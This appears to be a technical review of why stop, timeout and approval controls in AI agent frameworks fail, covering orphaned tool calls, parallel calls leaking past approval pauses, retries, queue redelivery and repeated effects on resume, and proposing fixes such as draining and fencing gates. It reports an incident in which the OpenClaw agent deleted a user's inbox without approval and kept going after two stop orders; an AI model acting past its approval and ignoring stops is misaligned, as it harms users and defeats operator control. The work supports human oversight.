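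ConnectOnion concludes that the framework must keep late results out of the agent's state and off the screen, while the tool must end the processes, connections and remote jobs it started. The company's new test checks the tool's cleanup. It starts a real child process, records its process ID, sends the stop and confirms that the process no longer exists. A leftover `sleep` is harmless, but a script uploading files could have kept running after the same "interrupted" message.

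By Joshi's own assessment, his harness passed its test that no new tool or model request follows a stop, but failed the broader checklist item, which requires the stop to hold everywhere.

### Four ways to handle a deadline

A timeout is a stop triggered by elapsed time, and developers often rely on one when nobody is watching the run. The six frameworks in Khan's tests handle timeouts in four ways.

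- **The effect lands after the timeout report.** This happened in LangGraph, LangGraph.js and the Microsoft Agent Framework, and Khan calls the result a timeout zombie. LangGraph's Python version and the Microsoft framework had no run timeout of their own, so he set the deadline in the surrounding program.
- **The work stops.** LlamaIndex Workflows passed the test, as did async tools in the OpenAI Agents SDK.
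- **The framework refuses the configuration.** The OpenAI Agents SDK raises an error if a developer attaches its timeout to a synchronous tool, which it could not stop.
- **The timeout report comes late.** CrewAI waits for the tool to finish, lets the effect land and only then reports that the deadline passed.

CrewAI's behaviour satisfies B4 because no effect occurs after the report, but the caller has to wait past the deadline and the action still happens. A program that set a ten-second limit to keep an email from going out late would wait past the limit and still send the email late. The OpenAI SDK's refusal is more useful because the developer learns about the problem before the tool runs. The user's report of a LlamaIndex handler that kept running after a timeout suggests that LlamaIndex's clean result may not extend to every kind of tool.

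### How often do models put risky calls side by side?

A model's own tool calls can cause a sibling leak only if the model requests a consequential action and another tool call in the same reply. Khan measured how often models do this on ten tasks he wrote, half of which asked the model to look something up and then act on it. Each task offered one consequential tool and two read-only tools, and each model attempted each task 100 times. He then connected four models to a real LangGraph workflow and ran three tasks known to provoke such replies.

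| Model | Consequential call combined with a read, ten tasks | Live runs that leaked, three tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14% | 133 of 300 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8% | 56 of 300 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4% | 26 of 300 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 2% | Not run |
| DeepSeek | 0% (V4-flash) | 0 of 300 (deepseek-chat) |

The percentages count only runs in which the model made the consequential call. Of all 1,200 live runs, 215 leaked, and every reply that combined the calls led to a leak. With GPT-4o, the same tasks leaked in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js.

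The perfect link between combined calls and leaks is due in large part to how Khan built the test. The models paired a consequential call with a harmless read, but his workflow put the approval request on one branch and the consequential action on the other. Given the same reply, an orchestrator that attaches the approval to the consequential tool itself should hold back the action and run only the read. The 215 leaks show that real models can trigger the fault in a workflow that contains it, but they don't measure how often deployed agents act without the required approval, and Khan doesn't claim they do.

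How often a model combines the calls also depends on the provider used to reach it. Llama almost never combined them when Khan used OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Through another provider, its rate rose to 8 percent overall and 90 percent on its worst task. To check whether caution explained the low rate on OpenRouter, Khan removed the consequential tool from one task. Llama, Gemini and DeepSeek still never combined the two harmless calls in 90 trials, while GPT-4o did so in 12 of 15.

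Replies with two consequential actions are more dangerous, because holding one for approval doesn't necessarily hold the other. Khan tested GPT-4o on five jobs, chosen because each requires two independent consequential actions, such as deploying software and notifying a team. The model requested both actions together in all 500 runs. This result applies only to jobs of that kind.

The rate was much lower on ordinary benchmark tasks. Khan ran GPT-4o and Claude on τ-bench, in which agents handle customer service for a shop and an airline. Their 431 turns with tool calls included 71 batches that contained a consequential call, and none of these also contained a harmless read. GPT-4o combined two or more writes (calls that change data) in nine of its 52 batches, while Claude did so in none of its 19. The samples are small, so zero in 71 is compatible with a true rate of about 4 percent, and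 zero in 19 with a true rate of about 15 percent.

In the same benchmark, the reference solutions to 60 of the 165 tasks contain at least two writes, so an agent often has the chance to combine them in one reply. τ-bench's own agent keeps only the first call in each reply, which stops calls from the same reply running together but also gives up the benefits of parallel work. Khan counted the calls before the agent discarded all but the first.

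The models in these tests are no longer the newest. GPT-4o, which combined calls most often overall, dates from May 2024, and its behaviour is a poor guide to how agents behave in late 2026. A new model or a changed setting for parallel calls can make combined calls more or less frequent, even if the orchestrator's code stays the same.

Public reports add little evidence about how often this happens. Khan found 13 direct reports of failed stop controls across three projects' issue trackers. Five concerned parallel approvals, but none described a sibling call taking effect while a person was deciding. An operator may never notice such an effect or may blame the tool, so the lack of reports is weak evidence that it doesn't happen.

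### What vendors promise about running work

Vendors are more open about the limits of cancellation than about the limits of a pause. Khan found no framework documentation stating that sibling tool calls continue during an approval pause. In November 2026, Zhan and colleagues compiled the cancellation controls of several frameworks and protocols from official documentation and released software kits, where many of the limits are described plainly.

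| Framework or protocol | What an operator can stop | What happens to running work |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph 1.2.16 | One run, or many at once | The run's worker stops, but a tool call may have started |
| OpenAI Agents SDK 0.24.0 | A streamed run, immediately or after the turn | Async tools stop at their next `await`; synchronous tools do not stop |
| AutoGen 0.7.5 | A run or the whole runtime | Async tools stop and code executors die; synchronous tools finish |
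| Semantic Kernel 1.45.0 | An orchestration or the whole runtime | Agents that have already received messages continue |
| CrewAI 1.15.28 | Nothing directly; it has time and iteration limits | Human review comes after execution |
| Agent2Agent protocol 1.0 | One task at a time | The agent tries to cancel, without a guarantee |

Three of these releases are newer than the ones Khan tested. The documented behaviour of the OpenAI Agents SDK matches his orphan result, since synchronous tools still don't stop. CrewAI has a hook that runs before a tool call and could serve as a gate, but some errors in the hook let the call proceed. The table is based on documentation, not repeated probes, so it doesn't show whether LangGraph 1.2.16 still has the sibling leak. By July 2026, LangGraph's developers had fixed several bugs in parallel approvals, but the request for a general barrier remained open.

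*Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents* (2026) tested parallel approvals in version 2.14.0 of Google's Agent Development Kit and found that the kit can lose a call that a person has approved, so the action never happens. The fault arises when the framework combines the replies to several approval requests. This is the reverse of a sibling leak, in which a call runs before anyone has approved or rejected it.

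The July 28, 2026 version of the Model Context Protocol recommends but does not require that a server stop processing an ordinary request and free its resources when it receives a cancellation. The server may ignore the cancellation if it doesn't recognise the request, has already finished it or cannot cancel it. The last exception is broad because it covers any tool whose author provided no way to stop it.

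In the Model Context Protocol, the cancellation signal depends on how the client and server connect. When they communicate through a program's standard input and output, the client must send a cancellation message. Over HTTP, the client cancels by closing the response stream, and the server must treat any disconnection by the client as a cancellation. A network fault can therefore cancel Carla's email even if nobody pressed Stop. When a request times out, the client likewise cancels it and stops waiting, with no assurance that the server has stopped.

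A cancellation can reach the server before the call it is meant to cancel. The Model Context Protocol's Ruby SDK can send an HTTP request and its cancellation on separate connections. If the cancellation arrives first, the server may ignore it as unknown and then run the request, even though the calling program has already received a cancellation error. In newer versions of the protocol, according to the SDK's documentation, the client instead cancels by closing the request's own connection, so there is no separate message that could arrive early.

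Strands runs all the tool calls in a reply at once by default. In that mode, the whole batch stops promptly only if every running tool honours the cancellation signal, according to Strands Agents' *ToolExecutorStrategy*. In sequential mode, the TypeScript version also checks for a stop between calls, so an operator who pressed Stop while the email to Ada was being sent would prevent the emails to Ben and Carla. In concurrent mode, all three might already have started. The TypeScript version gained this form of cancellation in April with Strands Agents' *v1.0.0-rc.3* (2026), whose release notes state that the framework never forcibly interrupts a running tool.

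In the TypeScript version, a tool that ignores the signal runs to completion, and the agent handles the cancellation only afterwards. The result marked "cancelled" should therefore come after the tool's effect. This satisfies B4 if the operator's screen shows "stopped" only after that result arrives, but not if it shows "stopped" as soon as the program calls `cancel()`.

*Agentao* (2026) presents a runtime for agents embedded in other software. The runtime likewise passes cancellation signals only to tools that support them. It gives every call a final log entry marking it as completed, failed or cancelled. If a tool never received the signal, a "cancelled" entry doesn't show whether the tool still carried out its action, such as sending an email.

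## How do retries, restarts and queues bring stopped work back?

Orphans and sibling leaks come from tool calls that are already running when a stop or a pause arrives. Other work is waiting at that moment in a timer, a job queue or a saved copy of the run, and it can start seconds or even days later. Programmers add these mechanisms so that a temporary fault doesn't lose work. Unless the code distinguishes an operator's stop from a fault, it restarts the unfinished work in both cases.

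### A retry timer that never rereads the flag

In the price-change example, Ben's email failed with a temporary error. Suppose the orchestrator checks the halt flag once, before the first attempt, and leaves any retries to the mail library. Events for this call could then run as follows.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | The orchestrator finds the flag clear and dispatches Ben's email |
| 0.2 s | The mail server reports a temporary error, and the library sets a half-second timer; the operator presses Stop, which sets the flag |
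| 0.3 s | No tool is sending anything, so the orchestrator reports that the run has stopped |
| 0.7 s | The timer fires, and the library tries again without reading the flag |
| 0.8 s | The mail server accepts the message, and Ben gets his email |

If each attempt counts as a separate dispatch, this retry breaks both properties of a sound stop. An orchestrator that waits only for running tools before it acknowledges the stop would make the same mistake, because no tool runs between 0.2 and 0.7 seconds. It would also have to wait until no timers are pending. Cancelling the timer helps, but the timer may already have fired, and its code may be waiting to run. The retry therefore has to check the flag and dispatch the call in a single step, like the first attempt.

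Retries often happen at several levels of a program, and a stop has to reach all of them. Joshi's harness retries failed model requests in six rounds of three attempts. He tested it with a relay that answered every request with an overload error. In each of three runs, the harness used all 18 attempts and gave up after about 260 seconds. It probably spent nearly all of that time waiting between attempts, so a stop at a random moment would most likely have come when no request was in progress. One of Joshi's rules is that no layer may retry a failure another layer has already retried, and he reports that his harness breaks it. The harness's display also restarted its count of attempts with each round and gave a time for giving up that was five to six minutes too late.

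A stop can cause a retry. Aborting a request usually raises an error, and code written for network faults may respond by retrying or switching to a backup model. Joshi lists a known corner case of this, where a harness treats a stop during a retry wait as a failure. He proposes a test that presses Stop in six phases of a turn, including a retry wait, and confirms that no new tool or model request follows. He also writes that checking before every tool start and every request "closes the race", which is true only if no stop can arrive between the check and the start.

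One stop test of his harness failed once in ten grouped runs, and he never found the cause. A narrow timing window could explain the failure, but so could a fault in the test.

A polling tool, which repeats a check until the result changes, contains a similar loop. Zuplo, an API management company, gave its AI assistant a tool that checks every five seconds, for up to 90 seconds, whether a software build has finished. The first version passed the user's abort signal to the pauses between checks but not to the checks themselves, so a slow check could keep the tool running after the user pressed Stop or after its own deadline. Zuplo fixed this by combining the abort and the deadline into one signal and passing it to every check and every pause. The overrun did little harm because the tool only reads a status, but the same mistake in a loop that retries a payment could let the payment go through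 after the user pressed Stop.

### A queue that redelivers the job

Large orchestrators often keep jobs in a separate queue service so workers on many machines can share them. These queues commonly provide at-least-once delivery, which means every job reaches a worker one or more times. A worker may receive a job without finishing it, so the queue keeps the job until the worker confirms completion.

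AWS's *Amazon SQS visibility timeout* sets out the rule for SQS, Amazon's queue service. When a worker receives a message, SQS keeps the message but hides it from other workers, for 30 seconds by default. The worker must delete the message after processing it. If the worker doesn't do so in time, the message becomes visible again, and the same worker or another one can receive it. Suppose that Carla's email is a job in such a queue:

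| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 0.0 s | A worker receives the job, and SQS hides it from the others |
| 0.2 s | The operator presses Stop, and the orchestrator kills the worker before it sends the email |
| 0.3 s | The screen shows "stopped" |
| 30.0 s | Nobody has deleted the job, so SQS makes it visible again |
| 30.1 s | A worker on another machine receives the job and sends the email |

Killing a worker stops its attempt at a job, but also keeps it from deleting the job from the queue, so a second worker can pick the job up. The second worker may have no way to learn about the stop, for example if the halt flag was only in the first machine's memory. The second worker needs a flag that all workers share, and the job has to carry an identifier for its run.

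A worker that finds the flag set must delete the job as well as refuse it, or SQS will deliver the job again after the next timeout. The documented way to decline a message is to set its remaining timeout to zero, which makes it available to other workers immediately. That suits a worker that is short of memory, but after a stop it brings the job back sooner than letting the timeout run out.

The delay before a stopped job returns depends on the queue's visibility timeout, a setting the operator may never have seen. AWS recommends making it as long as the application's slowest job, and allows up to 12 hours. With a ten-minute timeout, a stopped job can stay hidden for most of that time, and someone who watches for one minute after pressing Stop will see nothing wrong. If the timeout is shorter than the job, SQS can give a second worker the same email while the first is still sending it, even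 if nobody has pressed Stop.

Confirmation can also fail after the work is done. If the stop kills the worker after it has sent Carla's email but before it has deleted the job, Carla gets the email twice. AWS's *Amazon SQS at-least-once delivery* describes a rarer cause. SQS stores copies of each message on several servers, and if one server is unavailable when a worker deletes the message, the copy on that server can turn up again. AWS therefore tells developers to make applications idempotent, so that processing a message more than once does no harm.

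Idempotence prevents a duplicate email to Carla, but it doesn't enforce the stop. In the timeline, the worker at 30.1 seconds sends her the email for the first time, so there is no duplicate to detect. A developer could avoid redelivery by having workers delete each job before starting it. Stopped jobs would then never return, but jobs interrupted by an ordinary crash would also be lost.

### A resume that repeats a step

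An approval pause can last for days, so a framework usually saves the run, lets the program exit, and rebuilds the run from the saved state when the answer arrives. LangGraph saves progress between nodes but not within them. According to LangChain, the company behind LangGraph, a resumed node therefore restarts from the beginning, and any code before the approval request runs again.

Suppose that a single node emails Ada and then asks a person to approve the email to Carla:

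| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 10:00 | The node sends Ada's email, requests approval for Carla's and suspends itself |
| 10:20 | A person rejects Carla's email, and LangGraph restarts the node |
| 10:20 | The node sends Ada's email again |
| 10:20 | The node reaches the approval request, receives the rejection and skips Carla's email |

Khan tested the case where the person approves, and the earlier effect happened twice. LangChain's rule applies to any answer, so a rejection should repeat the effect too. For example, if the earlier effect was sending an email, rejecting a second email would send the first one again.

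His July 2026 study, *Stop Means Stop*, ran this test on five of its six frameworks.

| Framework | Effect repeated on resume? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Restarts the interrupted node |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Same design |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | No | Restores the progress of each step from a saved context |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | No | Keeps completed results with the data used to resume |
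| OpenAI Agents SDK | No | Keeps completed results with the data used to resume |
| CrewAI | Not tested | Could not save the state of a crew that has tools |

The clean results show that frameworks can avoid repetition, so it is a design choice. It is also easier to predict than a sibling leak. In Khan's sweep of 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, the node that held the approval request always ran again, but each completed effect happened only once because the effects were in separate nodes.

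Six of the 13 direct reports in Khan's collection of public incidents concern work repeated on resume, more than for any other failure. In a LangChain forum post, *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, Setu describes nodes whose early code is meant to run exactly once before a person checks the work. To guarantee that, Setu would have to split each node in two. The post also mentions an internal LangGraph setting that shows whether a node is resuming, but it turns on for automatic retries as well, so developers can't use it to distinguish a resume after a human decision from a retry after a network fault.

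A framework that avoids repeating completed work after an ordinary pause may still repeat it after a crash. *Resume Means Resume* (Khan, 2026), a follow-up study published in August, tested how five frameworks continue after pauses and crashes. LangGraph lets developers mark a function as a task and reuses the task's saved result on resume. Khan found that LangGraph 1.2.9 did not repeat recorded work after approval pauses, but did repeat it after the operating system killed the process by force. CrewAI's documentation says that restoring a saved run does not repeat completed work, but version 1.15.2 repeated completed methods that had side effects.

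The July test of LlamaIndex covered only a case where the step with the effect had already finished. When a LlamaIndex step waits for an answer partway through, the framework replays that step from the start, so developers need to make the earlier part "safe to re-execute", according to its documentation. Moving a workflow from one framework to another can therefore cause effects that used to happen once to repeat, with no error or warning. No two of the frameworks Khan tested behaved alike on all his measures.

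### Two saves with no fixed order

Whether LangGraph repeats work after a crash can depend on which of two saves finishes first. LangChain describes three levels of durability for LangGraph. The lowest saves a run only when it exits or pauses. The middle level saves in the background while the next step runs. The highest, called "sync", saves everything before the next step starts, which makes runs slower but keeps a reliable record.

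When a node finishes, LangGraph has two things to save. One is the node's writes, meaning the results it produced. The other is a new checkpoint, a snapshot of the run that replaces the previous one. Khan found that in "sync" mode LangGraph passes both to a shared pool of threads without making either wait for the other. If the process crashes while it is saving the checkpoint, recovery can go two ways:

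- **The writes reached storage first.** LangGraph finds the node's results and doesn't run the node again.
- **The writes had not reached storage.** LangGraph has no record that the node finished, so it runs the node again and repeats its effects.

When Khan injected a crash at the same point on different machines, the node reran and duplicated its effect on one but not on another. A developer who tested only on the second would have concluded that recovery worked. Several other developers reproduced the duplicate on different operating systems and processor counts. Three proposed changes to LangGraph would make it save the writes before the checkpoint. Khan leaves this fault out of his count of public incidents because he reported it to LangGraph himself.

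Saving in the right order would remove this race but leave a smaller gap, because the process can still crash after the mail server accepts Ada's email and before LangGraph saves anything about it. The mail server and LangGraph's storage are separate systems, so no order of saves inside LangGraph can close this gap. The service receiving the request would have to recognise a repeat, for example by an idempotency key.

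These crashes matter for stop commands because operators kill the program when the Stop button fails. Killing it ends the current work, but can leave a record that causes the program to repeat an action it had already taken when it next starts.

### What a durable-execution engine fixes

Temporal is a durable-execution engine, a system that lets long-running programs continue after a crash. It divides a program into a workflow, which decides what to do next, and activities, which act on the outside world. Temporal records the result of each completed activity in a history. After a crash, a new worker runs the workflow code from the start, but uses the recorded results of completed activities instead of performing them again.

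Khan also ran his tests on Temporal, since many engineers would suggest such a workflow engine as the remedy. He allowed each activity only one attempt so that Temporal's own retries could not produce a duplicate. The results therefore don't show what those retries would do after a stop.

- **Replay:** An activity had its effect before the workflow began to wait for approval. Khan then shut down the worker, delivered the decision and had a new worker replay the whole history. The effect happened only once.
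- **Approval pause:** One branch waited for a decision while a parallel branch ran an activity. That activity had its effect while the workflow reported its status as awaiting a decision, and a later rejection could not undo it.
- **Cancellation:** A blocking activity on a worker thread had its effect after the caller had observed the cancellation. The same activity stopped without any effect when it sent heartbeats, which are regular messages that tell Temporal the activity is still alive.
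- **Timeout:** An activity that outlasted its deadline still had its effect after the caller had received the timeout.

Heartbeats mattered because Temporal documents no other way to deliver a cancellation to a running activity. An activity that blocks on a mail server for a minute sends no heartbeats during that time, so it can't learn of the stop until the email has been sent. Temporal's history records the results of finished work, so it solves replay but doesn't affect work that is still running. The documentation is open about how cancellation and timeouts work, and nothing in it implies that a wait in one branch pauses the others. Khan therefore doesn't treat the approval result as a failure to do what Temporal promises. A team that adopted Temporal to get a reliable stop would still have most of the problem.

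### Approvals, messages and restarts that outlast a stop

An open approval request is also stored work, since one click can start the step. Joshi describes a corner case in which the operator stops a run while an approval request is still on the screen. Someone clicks Allow a moment later, and the step runs. Joshi therefore requires a stop to withdraw every open request, so that the harness refuses any later answer. His harness passed its scripted tests of this rule, which repeated the case 30 times to catch races.

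Two people, or two open browser tabs, can also answer the same request. In *Resume Means Resume*, Khan had several processes resume one paused run at the same moment. In 36 of 40 test configurations, every process carried out the approved action, so five processes would send five emails. In the other four, at least 93 percent of the possible repeats occurred. When the answers came one after another, only the first had an effect. Repeats were possible for about as long as the approved action took to run, so a slow payment would be more exposed than a quick one.

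Joshi requires the harness to deliver each message typed during a run in exactly one request to the model, show it in exactly one place, and keep it through a restart. These rules don't specify what happens to a waiting message when the operator stops the run. If the operator typed "email Dora as well" and then pressed Stop, a harness that preserved the message could begin a new turn with it. Joshi once saw his harness show a newly sent message twice, which breaks the second rule. He later assessed the harness in a mode that accepts no messages during a run, so that assessment didn't test any of the three rules.

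A restart can revive a whole turn. Some harnesses leave a marker on disk while they work so that they can continue after a crash. Joshi warns that if the marker survives a deliberate stop, the next start will resume the stopped work. He labels this point as reasoned, not fully tested.

The model can bring work back as well, if the harness gives it a false account of the stop. Joshi's rules for a stop have five clauses, and he found two of them false in his harness's one-shot mode:

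- The harness must later tell the model only what is true. Its false record of an aborted command after Ctrl-C broke this rule.
- The process must exit with its stated code after running its end-of-session programs. It exited about 30 seconds later with code 0, which normally means success.

The first failure can lead a model to repeat a command. If the model is told that the command never finished, it may reasonably call it again in the next turn, and no halt flag will block this new, legitimate call. The harness handled a crash better. In all three trials, when Joshi killed the harness four seconds into a 30-second command and then resumed the session, it reported to the model that the outcome was unknown and needed checking. It uses the same wording for calls that had never started. Joshi also counts this as a fault, but it only leads to an unnecessary check.

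### A stop order that waits behind the work

A stop command can also end up in a queue. In *Unable to cancel/interrupt ongoing agent execution*, Ihza_Fikri_Zaki_Karu reports this happening in Antigravity, Google's programming environment for AI agents. The user could not find a working Stop button while the agent ran a shell command, so they typed a message asking it to stop. Antigravity held the message back with the notice "Executor has not processed the previous input yet", and the message had to wait until the shell command finished or timed out.

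Both stop properties can hold in such a case even though the operator has stopped nothing, because the stop command sets the halt flag only after the work has ended. A useful stop therefore needs to bypass the queue for ordinary input. One option Joshi lists is a separate kind of request that goes ahead of the queue and names who ordered the stop. He considers it reliable but notes that it needs a protocol.

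A reply on the forum advised the user to close and restart the application, which would kill the running processes, or to wait for a 30-second timeout. If the trouble persisted, the reply advised deleting Antigravity's saved state. This single report doesn't show how many versions or users the problem affected.

A better-known failure from February 2026 is harder to classify. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* describes how Summer Yue asked OpenClaw, an open-source agent, to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but not to act until she agreed. The agent began deleting the inbox. She told it to stop twice, in different words, then ran to the computer and killed the processes.

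Commenters quoted in the article blame compaction, in which an agent summarizes earlier conversation to make room for new material. The large inbox filled the model's context, and the instruction to wait for approval was probably lost in the summary. That would explain why the deletions began, but not why they continued after two orders to stop. Commenters also noted that OpenClaw has a built-in response to a plain "stop" message, so orders worded differently may have gone to the model as ordinary text. The orders could also have waited behind running deletions, as in Antigravity, but the article includes no timings or logs to confirm this.

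## Which designs make a stop hold, and what do they cost?

An orchestrator can wait to acknowledge a stop until no further effects are possible, or it can have a component reject effects that arrive after the stop. Waiting is simpler but slower, because any running tool can delay the stop. Rejecting late effects works only if every effect passes through that component.

### A lock around check and dispatch

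The lock described earlier prevents any dispatch after the flag is set, and it adds little overhead because a worker holds it only briefly. It still allows one bad ordering, in which a call dispatched before the flag is set takes effect after the acknowledgement.

Holding the lock until the tool finishes would close that gap, but then only one tool could run at a time. *Atomix* (Mohammadi, Potamitis and colleagues, 2026) measured the delay from a similar lock, which an agent holds while it reads data, plans and writes. Four agents competing for the same records waited 112 milliseconds on average, and they waited 45 milliseconds even when they were working on different records. With 64 agents, a single global lock added about 2.4 seconds per task. Most of these tests simulated planning with a short pause, but a real model call of about 700 milliseconds would block every other agent for that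 long.

Another option is to move the locked check closer to the effect. In the runtime beneath Airlock, the containment system from Zhan and colleagues, a program on each host checks every registered effect again just before it commits, under the same lock that incoming stop commands take. It then records the effect and calls the device. Once a stop has reached the host, only effects that have already passed this check can still go through.

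The stop command still takes time to arrive. Zhan and colleagues planned for a delay of 400 milliseconds because 99 percent of commands in pilot runs had arrived within 329 milliseconds. In the main runs, the 99th-percentile delay for the busiest host reached 2,299 milliseconds.

### Draining before the acknowledgement

Draining prevents the bad ordering that the lock still allows. The orchestrator counts the calls in flight, and the stop handler waits for the count to reach zero.

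```
worker(call):
    with lock:
        if halt_flag: refuse the call and return
        in_flight = in_flight + 1
    run the tool until it has really finished
    with lock:
        in_flight = in_flight - 1

stop_handler():
    with lock:
        halt_flag = true
    wait until in_flight is 0
    tell the operator "stopped"
```

The worker must raise the count in the same locked step as the check. If it raised the count after releasing the lock, the stop handler could read zero in between and acknowledge the stop just before the email went out.

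Lowering the count too early causes the same error. A Python worker thread keeps running after its run is cancelled, so cleanup code in the cancelled task would lower the count while the thread was still sending the email. The thread itself must report that it has finished. The orchestrator must also cancel or count retry timers and queued jobs, since a count of running tools would not include them.

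With correct counting, both stop properties hold, but one hung tool can prevent the acknowledgement. The risk grows with the number of concurrent calls. If each call has a one in 1,000 chance of hanging, a stop issued while 100 calls are running has about a 10 percent chance of never being acknowledged.

A deadline can end the wait, but it leaves the outcome of the hung call unresolved.

### Why draining is harder across machines

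A single counter no longer works when an orchestrator spreads a run over several machines. Asking each machine in turn whether it is idle can make the run look finished when it isn't. Suppose machine A replies that it is idle. Machine B then sends A a job, finishes its own work and also replies that it is idle. Both replies were true, but the job is still in transit and will restart A when it arrives.

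Computer scientists call this problem termination detection. A distributed computation has ended only when every machine is idle and no message is in transit. Edsger Dijkstra's note EWD 998 describes a solution that, as lemmy notes in *ewd998*, a TLA+ tutorial, is due to Shmuel Safra. The machines form a ring and pass round a token, a small message that carries a running total and a colour:

1. Each machine adds one to its own counter when it sends a message and subtracts one when it receives a message. Receiving a message also turns the machine black.
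2. A leader turns itself white and sends out a white token with a total of zero.
3. A machine that receives the token keeps it until the machine is idle, then adds its counter to the total. If the machine is black, it turns the token black. It then turns itself white and passes the token on.
4. When the token returns, the leader declares the work finished only if the leader is idle and white, the token is white, and the total plus the leader's own counter is zero. Otherwise it starts another round.

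In the example, B has sent one message that A hasn't received, so the total is one and the leader keeps waiting. The colours are needed because a total of zero doesn't prove that all work has finished. Suppose A sends B a job after the token has passed B, and B starts work and sends A a reply. All the messages have arrived, so the total is zero, but B is still working. Receiving the reply turned A black, so A blackens the token and the leader starts another round.

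*Derivation of a Termination Detection Algorithm for Distributed Computations* (Dijkstra, Feijen and van Gasteren, 1983) used colours without counters. It marked the sender of a message black and assumed that messages arrive instantly. The later version added counters to allow for delays. After all work has ended, the leader may still need two more full rounds to confirm it, so the acknowledgement comes slightly late.

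Many orchestrators have a simpler structure, in which one program starts the work and helper agents delegate parts of it. Dijkstra and Scholten give a method for this case in *Termination detection for diffusing computations*. Each machine must send back a signal for every job it receives. It delays the signal for the job that first woke it until it is idle and has received signals for all the jobs it handed out. When the starting machine has received all its signals, the whole tree of work has ended. The method adds one message for every job.

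A stop can make the problem easier, because once every machine has confirmed that it will refuse new jobs from the run, a late message can't restart any of them, and each machine only has to wait for its own calls to finish. The full algorithms matter when running work may still hand out subtasks, or when some machines don't check the flag.

In *On Detecting Termination in the Crash-Recovery Model*, Freiling, Majuntke and Mittal show that no algorithm can solve termination detection if machines can crash and recover and messages can take arbitrarily long to arrive. A weaker version that allows a finite number of mistakes is possible under some conditions. For a stop command, each mistake would mean the screen shows "stopped" while work continues.

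### Killing a tool's processes

An orchestrator can avoid waiting for a hung tool by running it in a separate process and killing that process. As the leftover `sleep` command showed, the kill has to reach the whole process group. Even then, a child that has moved to another process group keeps running. Linux control groups are safer because they track a process's descendants even when they change process groups. The orchestrator should acknowledge the stop only after the operating system confirms that all the processes are gone.

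This leaves a race between the kill and the commit. If the child process running the database update dies before it sends the commit request, the database normally discards the transaction. If the child has already sent the request, the operating system may still deliver it after the child dies. The child's death alone doesn't show which happened, so the orchestrator has to query the database.

Killing also has drawbacks that draining avoids. Every tool needs its own process, and a tool killed mid-task can leave behind locks or half-written files. A grace period before the kill, as in ConnectOnion's repair, gives the tool time to clean up.

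### Structured concurrency

Counting calls by hand is easy to get wrong. Structured concurrency builds the count into the programming language or library. A program starts concurrent tasks inside a block, and the block can't end until all its tasks have ended. Cancelling the block cancels every task inside it, including tasks that other tasks started, and then waits for them. Kotlin, Swift and the Python library Trio offer such blocks.

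If the orchestrator acknowledges a stop only after the outermost block ends, no task inside that block can become an orphan. Blocking code is again the weak point, because Trio by default waits for a worker thread even after a cancellation. If a mail library hangs in that thread, the stop never completes. A programmer can tell Trio to abandon the thread instead, but the thread can then keep running as an orphan.

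Khan objects that structured concurrency deals only with cancellation. It doesn't hold a sibling call during an approval pause or stop a resumed run from sending the same email again. It also requires framework developers to rewrite the code that runs concurrent work. These are good reasons not to rely on it alone, but the rewrite is less of an obstacle for a new orchestrator. A structured concurrency block in one program also can't contain a job that has gone to a queue or to another company's server.

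### Fencing tokens

The designs so far are all meant to stop the sender. A fence makes the receiver reject late requests, so it works even if the sender is paused, hung or has not received the stop command.

*How to do distributed locking* (Kleppmann, 2016) explains the idea with a program that takes a lock with a time limit before it changes a file. The program may pause for longer than the limit, for example while its language runtime reclaims memory. Another program then takes the lock, and the first one resumes and overwrites the file. Checking the time limit just before writing doesn't prevent this, because the program can still pause between the check and the write. The request can also arrive late without any pause, and Kleppmann cites an incident at GitHub in which the network delayed packets for about 90 seconds.

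His remedy is a fencing token, a number that rises each time a program takes the lock. The program with token 33 pauses, and another program writes to the file with token 34. When the request with token 33 arrives, the storage server rejects it because it has already accepted a higher number.

In Kleppmann's example, the server receives token 34 with the second program's write. After a stop, nobody makes another write, so the server would still accept the old token. The stop handler therefore has to send the new token to the resource itself and wait for confirmation before it acknowledges the stop. A request with the old token either arrives first and takes effect before the acknowledgement, or arrives later and is rejected, so "no effect after acknowledgement" holds however long the network delays a packet.

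However, this works only if the resource itself checks for the stop. The company can make its own database run that check in the same transaction as the update, but it usually can't make an outside mail provider do so.

When a run acts in several places, the fences take effect at different times. Airlock holds the affected work everywhere, waits until every host has confirmed, and then releases the parts that are safe to continue. In one smart-home test, it blocked every lamp command that relied on bad data and let through all ten commands from an unrelated agent, while a block on all devices let through none of the ten. An operator who wants everything to stop can skip the release, but still has to wait for every host to confirm.

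### SoundGate, a fence in front of every tool

Khan built SoundGate to provide a fence for resources that have none. SoundGate is a small, separate Rust program that controls whether each effect may go ahead. A wrapper around each tool submits the effect to the gate and performs it only if the gate returns "release". The wrapper takes 22 lines in Python or 42 in JavaScript and requires no changes to the framework's code.

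SoundGate identifies an effect by the pair (run, key). The run is the unit that an operator can cancel, and the key is an idempotency key, which stays the same when the framework repeats the action. The key alone would not be enough, because rejecting an email in one run could then block an email with the same key in another. When a tool submits an effect, the gate makes these checks in order:

```
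submit(run, key, needs_approval):
    if run is cancelled:            refuse as cancelled
    if (run, key) was released:     refuse as duplicate
    if (run, key) was rejected:     refuse as rejected
    if needs_approval:              hold until someone decides
    record (run, key) as released
    answer "release"
```

Cancellation overrides approval, so an approval can't revive a stopped run. Cancelling a run marks it as cancelled and drops any effects the gate is holding for it. When a decision arrives, the gate releases the held effect only if the person approved it and nobody has cancelled the run. A lock makes these operations happen one at a time. Khan states four properties that should follow and has checked them with formal verification tools.

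| Property | Guarantee | Failure it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Hold until decided | An effect that needs approval waits for a decision | Sibling leak |
| Reject cancels | A rejected effect stays rejected if the tool submits it again | Effect despite rejection |
| Deduplicate on replay | The gate releases each (run, key) pair at most once | Repeated effect on resume |
| Fence on cancel | The gate refuses anything a cancelled run submits later | Orphan after a stop or timeout |

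In the price-change example, cancelling the run at the gate would block Ben's retry. It would also block Carla's email if another machine took the job from the queue, provided the job still carried the run's identifier. The fence covers only later submissions, so an effect that the gate released just before the stop can still happen after it.

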